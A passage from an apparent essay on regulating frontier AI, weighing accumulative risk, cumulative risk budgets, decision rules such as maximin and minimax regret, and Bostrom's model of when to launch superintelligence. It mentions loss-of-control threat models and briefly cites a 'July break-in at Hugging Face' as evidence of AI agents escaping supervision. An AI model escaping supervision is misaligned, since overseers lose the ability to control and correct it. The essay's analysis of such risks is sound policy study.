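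She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has filled public debate with fakes, made household devices easy to hack, spread mass surveillance and put large numbers of people out of work. None of these problems alone threatens humanity's survival. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, and unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust their institutions or each other riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

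A regulator who tests each model before release could miss the risk of a collapse that builds up across many AI systems. The harm depends on what other systems people are using and how fragile institutions have become, which tests of the new model don't measure. Assessing all of one developer's models together is also too narrow, because many companies may contribute. Something outside AI may also trigger the collapse.

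There may be no useful warning either. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still withstood shocks, and failures did not lead to stricter rules. The weakness became obvious only after the reserves had fallen too far. This gives less reason to share Cappelen and colleagues' hope that an accident would move humanity to ban dangerous AI in time.

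Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that recognizing the complexity helps us decide what to monitor, and that specialized bodies could watch different sectors and share what they find. This is a good reason to build such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would work. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would warn us that one was near. A precautionary rule for accumulative risk would need at least rough answers to both questions.

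Vredenburgh points out that decisive risk can build up too. Each slightly more advanced model may add a little to the probability of one sudden disaster, as in the eleven-release example. With accumulative risk, each new use of AI makes the eventual harm worse or more widespread. Adding up probabilities across releases helps with decisive risk but is much less useful for accumulative risk.

### A limit on total risk

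A cumulative risk budget could widen the scope by limiting the total risk from a series of activities. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose that society decide how much risk it will accept from AI systems per unit of time. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They would have developers translate the limit into test scores and the safeguards each score requires.

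Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process. They compare the limit to American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The comparison is imperfect because the aviation limit is a rate, so it allows twice as many failures if airlines fly twice as many hours. An annual limit for AI would instead force developers to reduce the risk of each release or to release less often. With a limit of 1% a year and the risks in the invented example, the eleventh release would have to wait until the following year.

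A budget also requires someone to decide when it resets, how to divide it among companies and, above all, how much of it each release uses. A budget of 1% a year allows a total risk of about 9.6% over ten years, which may be acceptable for a serious cyberattack and intolerable for extinction. If five developers each receive 1% and their risks are independent, the total is 4.9%. A developer who estimates the risk of each release at 0.05% instead of 0.1% can fit twenty releases into a 1% budget instead of ten, and nobody can yet measure such small probabilities well enough to catch the error. An outside body should therefore make or check the estimates.

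*CENTRY* (2026) proposes dividing a risk budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models, and continually updating the estimates. This might help track risk within one system, but a company could keep every system within its budget and still add to the total risk with each new one.

### Reviewing a developer or a policy

A regulator could instead review a developer's whole program at intervals, including planned models and those used only inside the company. She could then assess where the series is heading without assigning a probability to every step. She would need access to confidential plans and the power to delay the next model, so an independent auditor could do this work only with the company's consent or legal authority.

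*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a threshold that a company crosses if its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, with at least three months between the two models compared. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a company that released a model every month could never cross this threshold, however fast it improved. The paper proposes comparing the new model with an earlier one that is at least three months older. A program review must likewise look back far enough that a company cannot avoid scrutiny by taking smaller steps.

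The reviewer must also predict what the company will build and decide what belongs to the program. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a reviewer may have little to start from. And even if ten companies each run an acceptable program, the programs may be dangerous together.

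Only a government, or several governments acting together, can deal with that by assessing a policy instead of a product, asking what would happen if every developer could release models of a certain kind under certain conditions. A legislature can also turn a vague threshold into a precise one. Driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly one kilometer an hour over the speed limit, but drivers and police need a number. An agency that does not profit from the next release should enforce the threshold, because the temptation to allow one more will return whenever a developer reaches it.

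To assess a policy, a government must decide which releases to judge together. If the group is too small, the original problem returns. If it includes every AI system that will ever be built, the total risk may exceed any sensible threshold before the first release, and the government would have to restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones. A reasonable approach is to group releases that share a source of danger and that one rule could control. The government must also predict how many models the policy would let through and how companies abroad would respond, and count the benefits of those models as well as their risks.

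### Whether politicians will choose the wider scope

Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose a scope wide enough to lead to a ban on powerful AI, because they have been so short-sighted about climate change. The comparison is apt because emissions also cause harm in total, even though each contributor adds very little. The White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release also lends her view some support, since it focuses on individual releases.

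Vredenburgh's evidence is less persuasive about measures short of a ban. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons even though no single spray can did noticeable damage to the ozone layer. She also describes how central banks came to use stress tests, which estimate how a bank's holdings would survive a sudden shock. These examples show that governments can regulate a total or test a whole system's resilience. But the phase-out followed evidence of damage to the ozone layer, and stress testing became important only after a financial crisis, so they give little reason to expect governments to act before anything goes wrong. A risk budget that only spaces out releases should be easier to pass than a ban, and once it was law, politicians would not have to decide again for every model to judge releases together.

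Vredenburgh thinks that if they never choose it, we may be left deploying AI and hoping that an accident brings about a ban. She objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in order to get such an accident uses the victims as a mere means to protect others. If nobody intends the accident, we depend on luck, because it must be bad enough to change the law without being the catastrophe that the ban was meant to prevent. If the risk is accumulative, such an accident may not come until society is already too fragile to recover.

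## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unreliable

Once a government has decided which models to judge together, it must choose whether to let developers proceed or make them pause. If it had reliable probabilities, most decision theorists would tell it to pick the option with the best average result, perhaps with some allowance for risk. It doesn't, and the rules that philosophers and economists propose for this situation sometimes lead to different choices.

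### Three rules on one table

In this invented table, the numbers measure how well things turn out, and 0 means that life goes on roughly as it does now.

| | Advanced AI proves controllable | Advanced AI proves uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Pause that everyone keeps | 60 | 0 |

The pause scores 60 instead of 100 if AI is controllable, because it delays the benefits. If AI is uncontrollable, the pause gives people time to discover this and not build it.

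**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is −1000 and the worst outcome of pausing is 0, so maximin favors the pause. To use this rule, we only need to rank the outcomes, not say how much better one is than another.

**Minimax regret** compares each option with the best option in the same column. If AI is controllable, pausing leaves us 40 worse off than proceeding. If it isn't, proceeding leaves us 1000 worse off than pausing. The largest possible regret is 40 for pausing and 1000 for proceeding, so minimax regret also favors pausing.

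**Expected value** requires a probability. If p is the chance that AI proves uncontrollable, the two options are worth

Proceed: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

Pause: 60(1 − p) = 60 − 60p

The pause is better if 1040p is greater than 40, which means that p must exceed 40/1040, or about 3.8%.

The survey medians fall on both sides of this threshold. Pausing would be better at the AI researchers' 10%, while proceeding would be narrowly better at the 2022 AI experts' 3% and clearly better at the forecasters' 0.38%. The surveys asked about somewhat different outcomes, so this comparison is only an illustration. The threshold also depends on the loss we write in the table. If we replace −1000 with −10,000, it falls to 0.4%, and if we replace it with −100, it rises to 29%.

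Maximin avoids these difficulties, but it would select the pause even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder case, in which one option yields 15 or 5 and the other yields 7 or 6. Maximin selects the second option, even if we know the first has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

### A pause that may fail

Now suppose that rivals continue even if we pause. Pausing then yields 60 if AI is controllable and −1000 if it isn't. Maximin no longer favors the pause, because both options have the same worst outcome. Minimax regret favors proceeding, because proceeding has no regret in either case, while pausing has a regret of 40 if AI is controllable. Because the pause gives up benefits without reducing the threat, expected value also favors proceeding unless failure is certain.

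We may not know whether rivals would keep a pause, in which case the table needs a third column.

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable, and rivals would keep the pause | Uncontrollable, and rivals would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Pause | 60 | 0 | −1000 |

Maximin is still indifferent because the pause might fail, even if it is almost certain to work. This is a serious defect in a rule for choosing precautions, since few are guaranteed to work. Minimax regret again favors the pause, which could save us 1000 and lose us at most 40. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result from Chisholm and Clarke, who showed that minimax regret can recommend a precaution of doubtful effectiveness if the damage it might prevent is large enough. They favored precautions that do some good even if they fail at their main purpose. Better security for model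 weights might be an example, since it also protects a developer from ordinary theft.

Under the expected value rule, the threshold for p depends on the chance that rivals cooperate. If that chance is 50%, the pause is better when p exceeds 7.4%. If it is 10%, p must exceed 29%.

The two cautious rules can also conflict when a precaution does harm of its own. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate. The treatment might work, fail or prove unnecessary, but in every case it would harm animals that drink from the lake. He valued the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst outcome is therefore −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favors doing nothing. But the largest regret is 7 for doing nothing and 5 for treatment, so minimax regret favors treatment. Hansson thought that avoiding the worst case was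 the precautionary choice. If a pause could make the worst case worse by weakening cautious developers and then failing, that standard would favor not pausing, however likely the pause was to succeed.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Few people think maximin is a good rule for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it is reasonable under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them roughly as follows.

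1. We cannot know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or our knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes we consider are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A family that insures its house pays a small premium, which it can afford, to avoid a loss it could not bear.

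Forecasts of extinction differ so widely that frontier AI comes close to meeting the condition about likelihoods. But the condition only matters if the disagreement among forecasts would change the decision. If every credible estimate were above 3.8%, expected value would already favor the pause in the first table, and we wouldn't need maximin.

Loss of control also passes the test of realism under Resnik's standard of scientific plausibility. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement".

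The condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to meet for human extinction and harder for lesser harms, such as an expensive cyberattack. It also implies that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. A pause that rivals ignore does not guarantee an acceptable outcome, and even a pause that everyone observes may not, if Aaronson is right that AI could help us survive other threats.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone who meets it would care little whether she got 0, 60 or 100. A healthy person who is content with her life might feel that way, but someone with an incurable disease who hopes AI will help find a treatment is much less likely to.

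A defender of the pause can reply that it only delays most of the gains. In the table it gives up 40 instead of 100, and a six-week delay might give up far less. This makes the condition easier to meet for a short pause than for a permanent ban. But 40 is small only in comparison with 1000, and maximin was supposed to work without such comparisons. Whether 40 is worth giving up also depends on how likely the larger loss is. Most of us would give up 40 to avoid an even chance of losing 1000, but not to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing it.

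Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them, and extinction is an obvious candidate. However, Stefánsson observes that most people happily support AI research even if they know about its catastrophic risks, because they want fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. They may not have thought hard about extinction, so their support is only weak evidence of what they would accept on reflection. But a government cannot assume that its citizens would refuse every trade between a risk of extinction and benefits like these.

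Gardiner's conditions therefore fit a short pause that every frontier developer observes, at least for people who place a modest value on the delayed benefits. They fit an indefinite ban much less well. But *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that we cannot rank these practices from weak to strong. If so, a measure may fail Gardiner's conditions and still be a sensible precaution.

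### Why ignoring small differences causes trouble

Another way to make precaution less extreme is to keep a general rule against catastrophic risk but ignore small differences. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such rules are incoherent.

One simple precautionary rule is that we should reject whichever of two options is more likely to lead to catastrophe, and be indifferent if both are equally likely to. Suppose that two AI policies each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would probably be extinction under one and a collapse from which humanity recovers under the other. Under this rule we should be indifferent, although we should obviously prefer the policy under which extinction is less likely. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, acknowledges that a defender of precaution might avoid this problem by dropping the part of the rule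 about equal likelihoods.

Peterson's more careful rule applies only if one option is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to catastrophe and its chance of doing so is not negligible. Stefánsson proved that this rule also leads to a contradiction, using weaker assumptions than Peterson's. Suppose a government starts with a 1% risk of catastrophe and considers relaxing its AI policy in ten steps. Each step adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, which is too little for the rule to apply, and brings enough medical benefits to make the new policy at least as good as the previous one. The policy after the tenth step should then be at least as good as the original. But its risk is 2%, and if a whole percentage point is a sufficient difference, the original is better under the rule.

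If we call the original policy A₀ and the relaxed ones A₁ to A₁₀, and write ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "better than", the government believes that

A₁₀ ≽ A₉ ≽ … ≽ A₁ ≽ A₀, but A₀ ≻ A₁₀

This violates transitivity, the requirement that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A government with these preferences could relax its policy ten times, pay to restore the original, and then start relaxing it again.

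The proof assumes little besides the rule and transitivity. It assumes that a higher chance of a benefit can sometimes make up for a small increase in the chance of catastrophe, and that enough of these small increases add up to a sufficient one. It requires judgments that one outcome is more likely than another, but not numerical probabilities.

A defender might replace the rule about differences with a fixed threshold, so that we must prefer an option whose risk is at or below the threshold to one whose risk is above it. This rule is compatible with transitivity. But it conflicts with what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the principle that an option at least as good as another in every part should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to Miami in every season should prefer Boston overall. The principle doesn't apply where the parts affect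 one another. For instance, a person may reasonably prefer to have a few drinks on any given evening and still not want to drink every evening of the year.

A fixed threshold violates the principle even if the parts do not interact, for the same reason that it can approve every release in a series but reject the whole series. If the threshold is 1%, two agencies could each approve a use of AI whose benefits justify a 0.6% risk, but the government would have to reject the two uses together. To avoid all such conflicts, the government would have to assess every use of AI it will ever consider at the same time, which is impossible. This violation is less damaging than the failure of transitivity, because a cumulative risk budget can limit the total risk without making policy cycle through the same options.

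### Replies to the charge of incoherence

The philosopher Daniel Steel objected to Peterson's assumption that benefits can exactly offset an increased risk of catastrophe. We may only be able to sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence into strong, some, minimal and merely possible. With categories this rough, we could only choose arbitrarily how much extra chance of an excellent outcome exactly balances a little more evidence of catastrophe. Stefánsson therefore assumes only that the benefit can be large enough to offset or outweigh the added risk, and his proof still works.

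Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects that catastrophes and ordinary goods have no common measure, and that precaution matters most where we cannot compare likelihoods or even define the outcomes well. Stefánsson replies that two goods can lack a common measure and still allow some comparisons. We may not be able to rank a life with a little more freedom against one with a little more pleasure, but we can easily prefer a life full of pleasure to one with hardly any, even if the more pleasant life has slightly less freedom. He concedes that his results do not cover complete ignorance, where we cannot compare any likelihoods, but thinks we are almost never in that position.

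Stewart extends the conflict to cases in which we cannot compare some likelihoods or some values. His version of the trade-off assumption requires just one pair of options in which the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Under Peterson's careful rule, such an option is never acceptable, so the two directly contradict each other. The result is very general but less surprising than the word "incoherent" suggests, because it means that defenders of precaution cannot forbid every trade of a certain kind and also permit one.

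Defenders of precaution can respond by rejecting all such trades, which few of them want to do, or by limiting the rule to certain situations, as Gardiner does with maximin. Steel told Stefánsson that he thinks the results identify which standard principles of decision theory a defender of precaution must reject. Someone can still support a particular pause, but not by relying on a universal rule that overlooks small increases in risk, accepts some trades and still ranks policies consistently.

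### Using a range of probabilities

Stewart also describes a rule that combines trade-offs with caution. We start with a range of credible probabilities instead of a single one. We keep only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. From those, we choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

Suppose the credible estimates of p in the first table run from 0.4% to 10%. Proceeding is best at 0.4% and pausing is best at 10%, so both options pass the first step. Both do worst at 10%, where proceeding is worth −10 and pausing is worth 54, so the rule favors pausing. If the highest credible estimate were 3%, only proceeding would pass the first step. In this table, the rule favors pausing whenever the highest credible estimate exceeds 3.8%, so the choice depends on which estimates are credible.

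Paul Bartha and Steel reverse the order, putting avoiding catastrophe first and using expected value only afterwards. Their approach suits someone who thinks no ordinary benefit can justify a greater risk of extinction. Stewart's rule suits someone who wants a precaution to make sense on at least one credible estimate of its costs and benefits.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Precaution may be reasonable even if we know the probabilities. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) describes a student choosing between law and music. Law offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Music has a slightly higher expected value (1 against 0.99), but a student with only one life to live may reasonably choose law.

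Buchak's rule allows for this by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. We start with an option's worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance. For the first table, this gives

Proceed: −1000 + 1100(1 − p)²

Pause: 60(1 − p)²

The pause is now better if p exceeds about 1.9%, half the threshold under expected value. A more cautious person who used the fourth power would pause above about 1%. Unlike maximin, the rule still counts the benefits of proceeding, so a small enough risk will not outweigh them.

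Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She is writing about climate policy, which affects people not yet born, but extinction from AI would affect them too. She adds that caution matters most for a gamble we take only once, because the results of repeated gambles tend to average out. It is hard to decide how much caution is reasonable, and supporters and opponents of a pause will probably disagree about that too.

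Buchak's later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of caution is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, the case for precaution would remain even if forecasters agreed on the exact chance of losing control of AI.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these rules assume that the table includes every possibility. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a column for whatever we have failed to foresee. They give each column a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously we take it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1. We cannot know how well an option would do in the unforeseen column, so we set limits on how much better one option could be than another there.

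Suppose tests have ruled out every danger on a developer's list. In the one remaining listed column, which has a weight of 1, proceeding yields 100 and pausing yields 60. We give the unforeseen column a weight of 0.1 and assume that pausing is better there by 200 to 1000. The largest weighted regret is 0.1 × 1000 = 100 for proceeding and 1 × 40 = 40 for pausing, so minimax regret favors pausing. If we add up weighted values instead, pausing is better by 20 to 100 in the unforeseen column and worse by 40 in the listed one, so we cannot say which option is better.

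The example favors precaution because it assumes that surprises will be worse if we proceed. If an unforeseen event could make proceeding better by 1000, perhaps because only advanced AI could stop a new disease, the largest weighted regret would be 100 for both options. The method makes this assumption easy to see, but someone still has to choose the weight and the limits. Dominitz and Manski admit that choosing a weight for unforeseen events may be hard, and plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

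They also found that maximin works badly with such weights. If every outcome is positive, giving a column a weight of 0 turns all its outcomes into 0. That 0 becomes the worst case for every option, so all the options tie because of a possibility we have completely dismissed.

### Precaution and innovation

Opponents of precaution sometimes propose an "innovation principle" instead, which asks governments to consider how much innovation a regulation would prevent. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible, because both compare the harm of restricting a safe technology with the harm of permitting a dangerous one. If one harm is much greater than the other, a regulator should restrict or permit the technology, whichever avoids the greater harm, without waiting for better evidence. Otherwise,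 she should wait and monitor. The better her tests are at distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones, the more unequal the harms must be to justify acting regardless of the results.

Under this approach, a regulator can use a sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. The results may justify either a restriction or a wider release. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are a poor fit for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products depend, because these models have too many uses for anyone to credibly identify the consequences of a mistake. A trial of one system that reads X-rays in one hospital would be much easier to assess.

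### What each rule needs to support a pause

The table applies the rules to the invented values, first for a pause that everyone keeps, then for one that rivals have a 50% chance of keeping.

| Rule | Everyone keeps the pause | Rivals have an even chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | p above 3.8% | p above 7.4% |
| Buchak's rule, with squares | p above 1.9% | p above 3.8% |
| Stewart's rule for ranges | Highest credible p above 3.8% | Highest credible p above 7.4% |
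| Minimax regret | Any realistic chance of failure | Any realistic chance of failure |
| Maximin | Any realistic chance of failure | Indifferent |

Maximin gives the simplest argument for a pause but the least useful one, because it requires a guarantee that the pause will work, which no government can offer. Minimax regret can support a pause that might fail, but it does so however small the danger is, so it needs a separate test of which dangers are realistic. Buchak's and Stewart's rules suit the decision better because both count the benefits of proceeding and allow for the chance that a pause will fail. Stewart's rule also does not require us to agree on a single probability.

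Someone using these rules can support a pause while thinking that AI will probably turn out well. She needs to believe that the chance of disaster is at least a few percent, or that such an estimate is credible, and that the pause has a reasonable chance of preventing the disaster. The pause must also sacrifice little compared with the loss it might prevent. If it sacrificed 400 instead of 40, the pause would have the higher expected value only if p exceeded 29%, even if everyone complied.

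## Weighing a restriction against the danger it addresses

A pause that gives up 40 units of value to avoid a possible loss of 1000 is easy to defend. We don't have such figures for real restrictions, and the restrictions can be dangerous themselves. Defenders of the precautionary principle need the proportionality requirement to answer the best-known objection to the principle.

### Trivial or self-defeating

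The precautionary principle faces what Steel calls the dilemma objection. A weak version like Principle 15 seems trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, defend the principle but agree that such wording amounts to little more than a ban on arguing from ignorance. A strong version, which requires precautions against every plausible and serious hazard, forbids the very precautions it requires, because regulations carry risks too. It would forbid both training a superintelligent system, which might lead to extinction, and banning it, which might leave us without a treatment for the next pandemic.

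The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the critic most associated with this objection. According to Steel, Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

Several replies fail. Requiring a minimum probability of harm doesn't help if the dangers of the precaution also exceed that minimum. Sandin suggested that each precaution is taken in a context where one danger matters. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection, and the risk of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate issue. Steel answers that nobody has a good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect when choosing a treatment. Other philosophers argue that our duty not to cause harm outweighs our duty to prevent it, which seems to favor stopping developers. But a government that halts AI is also acting, so the duty not to cause harm applies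 to any harm the halt does.

### The Commission's criteria and Steel's two tests

The European Commission offered officials a more practical answer in a communication on the principle in February 2000. It wanted precautionary measures to be

- proportional to the level of protection that officials have chosen
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable cases get comparable treatment
- consistent with earlier measures in similar areas
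- informed by the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- open to review as new scientific data arrive
- clear about who must produce the missing evidence.

The Commission added that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. The non-discrimination criterion would count against an AI pause that covered one company but exempted a rival with an equally capable model. But officials must still choose the level of protection without help from the criteria.

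Steel thinks proportionality resolves the dilemma, but he finds the usual wording, that a response should match the size of the risk, too vague. He replaces it with two tests. **Consistency** requires that the reasoning that recommends a precaution not also rule it out. To apply it, we state which harms matter and how much evidence we need, then check whether the precaution itself threatens such a harm by the same standard of evidence. **Efficiency** requires us to prefer the less costly of two equally adequate measures.

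He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that the principle constrains how we decide, because it rules out procedures that uncertainty would paralyze. That includes uncertainty about the costs of a precaution, so a law that barred a pause until economists had worked out its full cost would violate the constraint. Governments sometimes impose such requirements, so the constraint isn't empty. It also means we have to weigh a pause using rough estimates, because waiting for good ones would be deciding to let development continue.

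### Both tests applied to a pause

Suppose we must avoid any policy that could plausibly lead to extinction, by Resnik's standard of plausibility. This rule forbids frontier development, but it also forbids a pause, because a less careful developer might take the lead and lose control of its system. The rule therefore can't help us choose between the two.

We could demand stronger evidence, such as test results, incidents or close precedents. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can escape supervision. The claim that a six-week delay by one company would cause a catastrophe rests almost entirely on argument, so such a delay could pass the consistency test. A ten-year ban that governments enforced by threatening foreign data centers might fail it, because many threats have led to war.

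Claims about the danger of AI and claims about the harm of restricting it have to meet the same standard of evidence. A campaigner who counts a survey of experts as evidence that AI might kill us cannot dismiss experts' warnings about bans as speculation. An opponent of restrictions who demands proof that AI is dangerous must also demand proof that a pause would help China.

The result of the efficiency test depends heavily on what counts as adequate. Suppose that a global halt would reduce a 5% risk of catastrophe to 1%, while strict security rules would reduce it to 1.2% at a tenth of the cost. If an adequate measure must bring the risk down to 1%, only the halt qualifies, so it passes the test despite costing ten times as much. If 2% is low enough, both measures qualify, and the security rules are preferred because they cost less. The philosopher Jonathan Birch also assesses adequacy before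 cost in his tests of proportionality.

### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed argument that delay does serious harm. He considers only people who are already alive and compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

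His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

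This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk today, m₀ the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1400) and r the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to wait is

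t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
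| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. With an initial risk of 10%, the AI researchers' median estimate, waiting makes sense only if safety work would reduce the risk by more than about 20% a year. If it would halve the risk every year, the best delay is about 19 months.

Under the model, launching can be optimal even when the risk is very large. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance that the AI kills everyone has fallen to about 19%.

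Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks, because they can then study the system itself. In one version of the model, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows. A risk of 20% today justifies a pause of about nine months after AGI exists, and a risk of 50% justifies about sixteen months. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and slowing down just before deploying it.

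This is an argument against pausing early, but it supports some restrictions developers could adopt now. If researchers learn most from a finished model, developers should leave time between training a model and using it widely.

### How far the model can be trusted

The results depend on values as well as facts. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice under the basic model is to launch immediately. If we count each future year of life as worth 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If we also assume that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. Bostrom adds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, so no single date can suit everyone.

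Adding up years of life would also justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch, and it would be the same if there were instead a 97% chance that everybody died. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, so a higher average cannot be enough to justify one. Later versions of Bostrom's model give less weight to very long lives, but with a risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, this extends the best delay only from 6.7 years to 8.4.

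In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favor of speeding up AI, although its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a view that considers only existing people may be part of a more complete ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, an age at which Bostrom's model implies more impatience for superintelligence than average.

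The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom set aside deliberately. He cites his own 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and we count everyone who might ever live. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to accepting terrible costs over the coming decades for the sake of benefits over the next billion years, because nobody can predict that far ahead. This is a good objection to a calculation that depends on the distant future, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a pause so that her children survive.

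Some utilitarians question whether human extinction would destroy most of the future's value. If the AI systems that replaced us were conscious and lived well, their civilization might, on an impartial view, be worth as much as ours. We have no good evidence that such systems would be conscious, let alone happy. Extinction would also kill the people whose interests the case for acceleration is supposed to protect.

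Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reached a milder conclusion by comparing the danger of launching AGI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He argued that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish decision-makers who want to survive should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques may encourage them to launch earlier.

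These models give much stronger reasons against long delays than short ones. About 7.1 million people die in six weeks. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a six-week delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of killing eight billion people by more than 0.09 percentage points. A one-year delay would need to reduce that chance by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The calculation counts each death equally and ignores other benefits of AI, but it overstates how many deaths a delay would allow, because no new model will end all death on the day of its release.

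### What happens elsewhere during a pause

A short delay by one developer may still fail to reduce the risk by even 0.09 points, or may increase it. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 40%, with a 20% risk. The total risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

If the careful developer pauses, it might reduce its own risk to 2% but fall behind, giving the rival a 60% chance of being first. The total rises to 12.8%. If the careful developer publishes what it learns during the pause, and this lowers the rival's risk to 15%, the total is 9.8%. The value of one company's pause can therefore depend on whether its competitors use the safety work.

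Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But at present, that would limit the pause to a few months at most. A government can impose a longer halt, though it may exempt military projects, which are more secretive and more likely to have destructive aims. An international prohibition could cover those projects, but governments might cheat, and strict enforcement would require a powerful surveillance system. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

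Some of these are reasons to design a pause well rather than to reject one. A pause that exempts the military, for example, is badly designed. But a government has to choose among the pauses it could actually get, so it should count the chance of ending up with a bad one against trying for a pause.

Even if everyone complies, a halt in training could lead to a sudden jump in the computing power used for the next model. Suppose that the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers normally use all of it for one new model a year. If they stop training for three years while chip production continues, their next model could use eight times as much computing power as the last. They would skip the models with two and four times as much, from which they might have learned what goes wrong. To prevent this jump, an agreement could also limit chip production, which would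 affect many harmless uses of computing. It could instead make developers resume in steps, which would extend the restriction beyond the official end of the halt.

### When a pause serves each state's own interest

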